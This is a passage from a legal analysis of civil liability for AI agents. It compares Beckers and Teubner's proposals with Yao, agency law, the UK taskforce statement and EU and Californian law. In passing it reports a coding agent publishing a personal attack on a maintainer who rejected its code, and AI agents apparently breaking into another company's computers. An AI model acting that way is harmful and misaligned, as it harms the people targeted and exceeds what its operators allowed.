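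American law also has a doctrine for people who do wrong together. Under section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person is liable for harm from another's wrong if they acted on a common plan or knowingly gave substantial help. Yao uses this doctrine as a starting point for AI agents. In Yao's approach, courts would read the log of the interaction and classify the particular step that did the harm, instead of attributing everything to a group.

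Yao's example closest to the newsroom is a coding agent. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that the agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had given the agent broad freedom and did not review the post. Yao would ask how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether the operator ignored warning signs. Yao might hold the developer or deployer primarily liable if the system allowed publication without a review step. Beckers and Teubner would probably call this digital assistance and hold only the operator liable.

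In the newsroom, a court might be able to use a log to identify who made which mistake, and could then divide the fault without any network shares. Yao would also let courts draw adverse conclusions from missing logs, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them. This is a good way to deal with firms that might keep poor records to turn a case of assistance into a hybrid. But concerted action requires somebody to have committed a wrong. If the log shows that every human and every program did its job properly, the victim gets nothing under the doctrine, and enterprise liability is meant for this case. Yao concedes that the framework has not been tested against court decisions, and that funds or compulsory insurance may have to help when the liable party cannot pay.

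### Digital interconnectivity: the industry pays

Fund liability covers the losses that interconnected algorithms cause together by breaching a duty, which the other two rules do not cover. The fund compensates the victims, and a regulator administers it and decides on claims. Firms pay into the fund in advance according to their market share. For financial markets, Beckers and Teubner suggest that the users and producers of trading algorithms pay a relatively small access fee.

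After harm occurs, the regulator can call on firms according to their "problem-solving capacity", meaning their ability to repair the damage and prevent more of it. It could order them to reverse what the algorithms did, build barriers between systems, slow the systems or, as a last resort, shut them down.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three firms run all the trading programs in a market and have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. They have paid $30 million, $18 million and $12 million into a fund. A crash costs investors $90 million, of which $30 million is from an ordinary fall in prices before the programs broke any rule. The fund pays the other $60 million, which empties it. The regulator then orders the smallest firm, which has the best engineers, to build a system that slows trading in a panic, which costs the firm $30 million. That firm has now paid $42 million, almost half of the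 $90 million the three firms have spent in total, though it has only a fifth of the market.

Assigning the repair according to capacity may be the quickest way to get it done, but it penalises competent firms, giving them a reason to hide what they can do or to leave the work to a rival. Beckers and Teubner do not say whether the fund would reimburse a firm for such work. If it did, the firms most able to do the repair would still do it, but the cost would be divided by market share, which seems fairer.

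The example assumes that we can tell when "the programs" broke a rule, which is difficult if each program behaved correctly on its own. Beckers and Teubner attribute the wrongful act to the whole risk pool, the set of algorithms and firms that the law groups together for this purpose. But a pool is not a party to any contract, and existing rules of conduct apply to firms and traders. If one firm broke such a rule, the victim may have an ordinary claim against that firm, but if none did, it is hard to see what the pool breached.

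Lawmakers could solve this by writing a rule about the combined result. The rule might, for example, prohibit automated trading from moving a share's price by more than 20% in a minute without new information. A breach would make the fund available even if no single firm was at fault. Such a rule would also distinguish crashes from normal volatility, but a legislature or regulator would have to write one for each market. The fund would then depend on the sector-by-sector lawmaking that Beckers and Teubner hoped to avoid.

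Another difficulty is that algorithms interact across borders, while victims bring claims in their own countries. According to García-Micó, Beckers and Teubner would ideally create the fund through a worldwide legal instrument and have individual countries administer it. Since the necessary cooperation is unlikely, they propose a European fund that other countries might copy.

### Why Superfund is a poor model for paying victims

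Beckers and Teubner model their fund on the American Superfund, a 1980 law on contaminated land. They say that the law aims at clean-up, prevention and compensation for affected individuals, but they are wrong about compensation. The statute, as compiled by the U.S. Congress (2021), defines "damages" as injury to or loss of natural resources. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises Congress, says that liability under the law excludes personal injury, property damage and medical costs, and that only federal, state or tribal trustees may claim for natural resources. The Environmental Protection Agency contrasts this with the Oil Pollution Act, which also makes polluters liable for property damage and lost profits.

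Superfund is a better model for Beckers and Teubner's "digital clean-up". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains that the government can order polluters to clean up a site, or do the work itself and recover the cost from them. The trust fund pays when the government cannot find the polluters or they cannot pay. Beckers and Teubner also keep their fund as a last resort. But courts have read Superfund liability as strict and joint, so the government can make a polluter pay without proving a breach of duty.

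The financing history shows that a fund victims depend on can lose its main source of money. Taxes on petroleum, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied most of the money, but the power to collect them expired at the end of 1995. General taxpayers made up much of the shortfall, and the chemical tax resumed only in July 2022. Opponents complained that the taxes also fell on businesses that had not polluted. Firms whose trading programs had caused no harm would make the same complaint about an access fee.

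The vaccine fund in Vladeck's footnote is a closer match for compensation. A tax on vaccines pays for the fund, which compensates injured children without proof of fault. Claimants who find the offer inadequate may still sue the manufacturer, but most cases end without litigation. A similar fund for interconnected algorithms could compensate victims without establishing whose duty was breached, though it would still need a way to distinguish a compensable crash from ordinary market losses.

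## Finding a legal basis: could a court apply the rules today?

A compensation fund needs legislation because no court can charge trading firms an access fee or appoint a regulator to pay out the money. Beckers and Teubner accept that fund liability depends on political and administrative decisions. A judge could more plausibly adopt their rules for assistance and hybrids, but both sets of rules require the law to treat an algorithm as more than a tool.

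### The legal status of the algorithm

Beckers and Teubner give the algorithm limited legal capacity only in digital assistance. It could make contracts that bind its user and perform or breach the user's duties. It would not need assets, because the user would pay.

For hybrids, Beckers and Teubner prefer to make the algorithm a member, or node, of the network. This is a middle course between two other options they consider. One is to give the hybrid itself rights and duties, which they say would break completely new ground. The other, more cautious option is for courts merely to interpret the parties' contracts in light of their purpose, which current law already allows. Making the algorithm a node has little practical effect, since the software pays nothing and the firms and people around it share the cost. It mainly lets a court attribute a decision to the whole group, including the software.

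When many algorithms interact, each is only part of a risk pool, and the law must define which algorithms the pool includes. After the 2010 flash crash, someone would have had to decide whether the pool included only the high-frequency programs or also the mutual fund's selling algorithm. That choice determines who pays, so it belongs in the legislation that creates the compensation fund.

### Could judges grant limited capacity?

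Beckers and Teubner admit that algorithms do not yet have the capacity that principal-agent liability requires. They say courts can grant it, "as they have done in the past with certain associations of human actors", but they give no example and cite no case.

Judges can create a new legal actor, though legislators may undo the consequences. In 2001 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a civil-law partnership could have its own rights and duties in dealings with outsiders. A century earlier, in the *Taff Vale* case, the House of Lords let a railway company sue a trade union in the union's own name, although the union was not a corporation. Parliament gave unions immunity from such claims five years later.

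But the partnership and the union already had members, representatives and property, so recognising them gave claimants access to that property. An algorithm has no property, and recognising it would create a new liability for its user. A judge might reasonably leave such a liability to the legislature, especially as users would have had no chance to insure against it.

Many contract claims do not require the algorithm to have legal capacity. Beckers and Teubner's concern makes most sense in German law, where damages for breach of contract generally depend on fault and a party answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform. A program is not a person and cannot be at fault, so the party has no fault of the program's to answer for. In English and American law, someone who promises a definite result is usually in breach if they don't deliver it, however careful they were. A fund manager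 who agrees to a $100 million cap breaks the contract when the account exceeds it, whether a clerk or a program placed the order. But if the manager promised only reasonable care, and chose and supervised the program well, the client has no claim for breach when the program makes a mistake.

### American agency law treats programs as tools

Beckers and Teubner published in an American journal and cite American scholarship and the Superfund statute, but no American court decision. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on people who act for others, is the natural place to check their claim. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the official comment on section 1.04: "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Under the comment, programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them.

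Under section 1.04, a person must be able to hold rights and incur obligations. An algorithm with limited capacity does not meet this test, because it can only perform or breach its user's contract and has no rights or obligations of its own. An American court would have to change the definition of a person or accept an agent that is not a person.

Agency law already accepts agents with reduced capacity. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make alone. Beckers and Teubner could use this as a precedent, although a minor, unlike an algorithm, is a person who can own property and owe duties.

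Powell would go further than they do and recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. The comment calls programs instrumentalities only "[a]t present", and Powell thinks its drafters had in mind simpler software that follows instructions in a predictable setting. Powell also describes a workaround proposed by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, puts a program in control of it and leaves it without human members. The program can then act through the company, which is a legal person. State legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes, and a victim could recover nothing from a company with no money, just as with an e-person that has none.

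Treating the program as a tool can leave its user liable where an employer would not be. An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee acts outside the scope of the job, which lawyers call a frolic. According to DeMott, a user has no comparable excuse for a malfunctioning program, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. This helps people who made a contract through the program, but it does less for accident victims, who normally have to show that the tool's user was careless. Limited capacity would therefore make the biggest difference in tort.

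Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software because that law controls human agents partly through the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. They would rather build limits into the software and the interfaces it uses to reach other systems. Their objection barely weakens the case for principal-agent liability, which puts pressure on the user rather than the program. But their solution could make that liability rule less necessary. If a simple technical limit would have blocked an order above the cap, a manager who failed to install it was probably careless, and would then be liable for the loss under ordinary negligence law.

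### What the UK statement closes and what it leaves open

The most detailed official answer so far is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce published it on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but Fountain Court Chambers report that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency.

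The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because an AI is not a legal person. Jacob Turner helped to write the statement and Ryan Abbott belonged to the expert group that advised on it, although Beckers and Teubner list both as supporters of vicarious liability for AI. Neither has necessarily changed position. The drafters were describing current law, and Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they were not proposing reforms. If the taskforce is right, an English judge could not apply principal-agent liability without departing from current law.

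English law can reach some of the same cases through non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge just by delegating the work. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the taskforce's example of a National Health Service (NHS) trust that buys a diagnostic program from a developer. If a defect in the program harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust may be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. This is close to what Beckers and Teubner want, since the organisation that delegated the task pays. It is also fairer to that organisation, which can then seek a contribution from the developer.

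Such duties are rare, however. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, say they may also arise in prisons, care homes and schools, but an investor's contract with a broker seems quite different from these settings. They also explain that the duty, as the UK Supreme Court defined it in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), makes an organisation liable for its contractor's negligence. So it is unclear whether the trust would still have to pay if the developer was careful too. The patient could not fall back on a claim against the doctor. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that a negligence claim may fail if the clinician reasonably relied on a program that turned out to be wrong.

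The taskforce points to material contribution, the principle for harms that several breaches cause together. In an example that Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe, a plant run by humans and a plant run by an AI system negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and only the combined amount takes the pollution above a threshold. Sell orders in a flash crash can add up in the same way. But the principle requires breaches, so it would not help the victims of a crash or of a newsroom's false accusation if everyone involved had been careful.

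English courts have two other ways to help a claimant who cannot prove what caused the harm. Under the *Fairchild* decision of 2002, it can be enough to show that the defendant's breach materially increased the risk of injury. A&O Shearman note that courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it would not currently help with lost money or a damaged reputation. Courts can also read a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach made proof difficult. Mandagere gives the example of a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. Reading the evidence this way would give firms less reason to keep poor records in the hope that a court would treat a case of assistance as a hybrid.

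The clearest overlap with principal-agent liability concerns foreseeability. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Principal-agent liability begins almost where that liability ends, because it requires a decision that no programmer could foresee or explain. The size of the remaining gap depends on how broadly a court describes the act. If judges ask about the general kind of act, few acts will be unforeseeable. For example, any programmer could predict that a trading program will sometimes take too much risk, even though none could have predicted one particular trade.

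The claimant must still prove that somebody was careless. The taskforce accepts that without fault, and outside a narrow area of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". It therefore agrees with Beckers and Teubner that a responsibility gap exists but doesn't think the gap justifies a special regime for AI.

Beckers and Teubner also disagree with the statement about who should pay. Pinsent Masons report from the statement that the more an AI can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Beckers and Teubner draw the opposite conclusion from autonomy and make the user alone pay. But for the most autonomous systems, A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that English courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops further.

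Whittaker lists contract formation by AI and the use of AI by public authorities among the subjects the taskforce left out. Both matter to the article because limited capacity is partly meant to let algorithms make contracts, and Beckers and Teubner hope to extend their rules to public authorities.

### Liability without a new legal actor

Mihailis Diamantis, another scholar whom Beckers and Teubner list under vicarious liability, has suggested treating an algorithm's conduct as the company's own. A company can act only through others, so the law already has to decide whose acts count as the company's. If K1's trades counted as the investment manager's own, the court would not need a second person to attribute the wrong to.

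A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl discuss. The airline's chatbot had promised a customer a price that it did not want to offer. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal treated them as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. This gave the customer the same result as principal-agent liability would, without the tribunal having to grant the chatbot any legal capacity.

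This approach suits a company that runs its own software. It fits the private owner of a driverless car less well, and it does not help when several companies' programs together cause a loss. A court would also have to decide what counts as careless conduct by a program.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would build on negligence instead. The article concerns foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits them because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses and takes more account than its rivals of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. Ramakrishnan wants courts to make two changes:

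- Developers would owe a wider duty of care, covering economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would.
- A claimant could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

The second change would remove much of the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a model. Hugging Face could use it against OpenAI, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime when people do it. K1's investor would gain little, since selling shares in a falling market is far from a serious wrong. The victims of a flash crash in which each program behaved properly would also gain little.

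Ramakrishnan also rejects vicarious liability as the main basis for AI cases, objecting to its limited scope, the lack of a baseline for judging "artificial negligence", and a "remedial black-hole problem" with artificial agents. Beckers and Teubner are open to the second objection because they do not settle the standard for judging an algorithm's conduct.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and therefore also wants regulation before release. Principal-agent liability could make this problem worse. The user pays for an unforeseeable error, but the developer might be liable for a foreseeable one, and a developer that studies its model may make more of its errors foreseeable.

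The American Law Institute is working on principles of civil liability for AI, but it has confined the project to physical harm. The principles could help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but none of Beckers and Teubner's three cases involves physical harm. K1's investor and the victims of the flash crash lost money, and the newsroom's victims lost their reputations. A court deciding any of these cases would have to find another legal basis.

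### What legislators have chosen

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made such claims easier to win. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal did not follow Beckers and Teubner's scheme, because it still required a human or corporate wrongdoer and gave the algorithm no legal status. Its withdrawal leaves most claims for purely financial loss to the law of each member state, so the gap they identified remains.

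The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for defects and expressly covers software and AI, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. English law is narrower and would probably cover a smart fridge with AI inside, but not the same AI sold as software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this limit.

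The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive could help the patient whose appointment the clinic's booking software moved, if the delay harmed their health, but it does not help someone who lost only money or reputation.

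All three of Beckers and Teubner's cases fall outside the directive, which supports their claim that product liability leaves considerable gaps. But the directive conflicts with their view of what an algorithm is, because it extends rules written for objects to autonomous software.

California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law partly supports Beckers and Teubner, because it stops people from using a machine's independence to avoid liability. But it does not make the AI a legal actor, and it applies to developers as well as users, whereas principal-agent liability applies only to the user.

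The law does not create a new claim, and defendants keep their other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI itself was careless, whereas under principal-agent liability a breach of duty by the agents could be enough.
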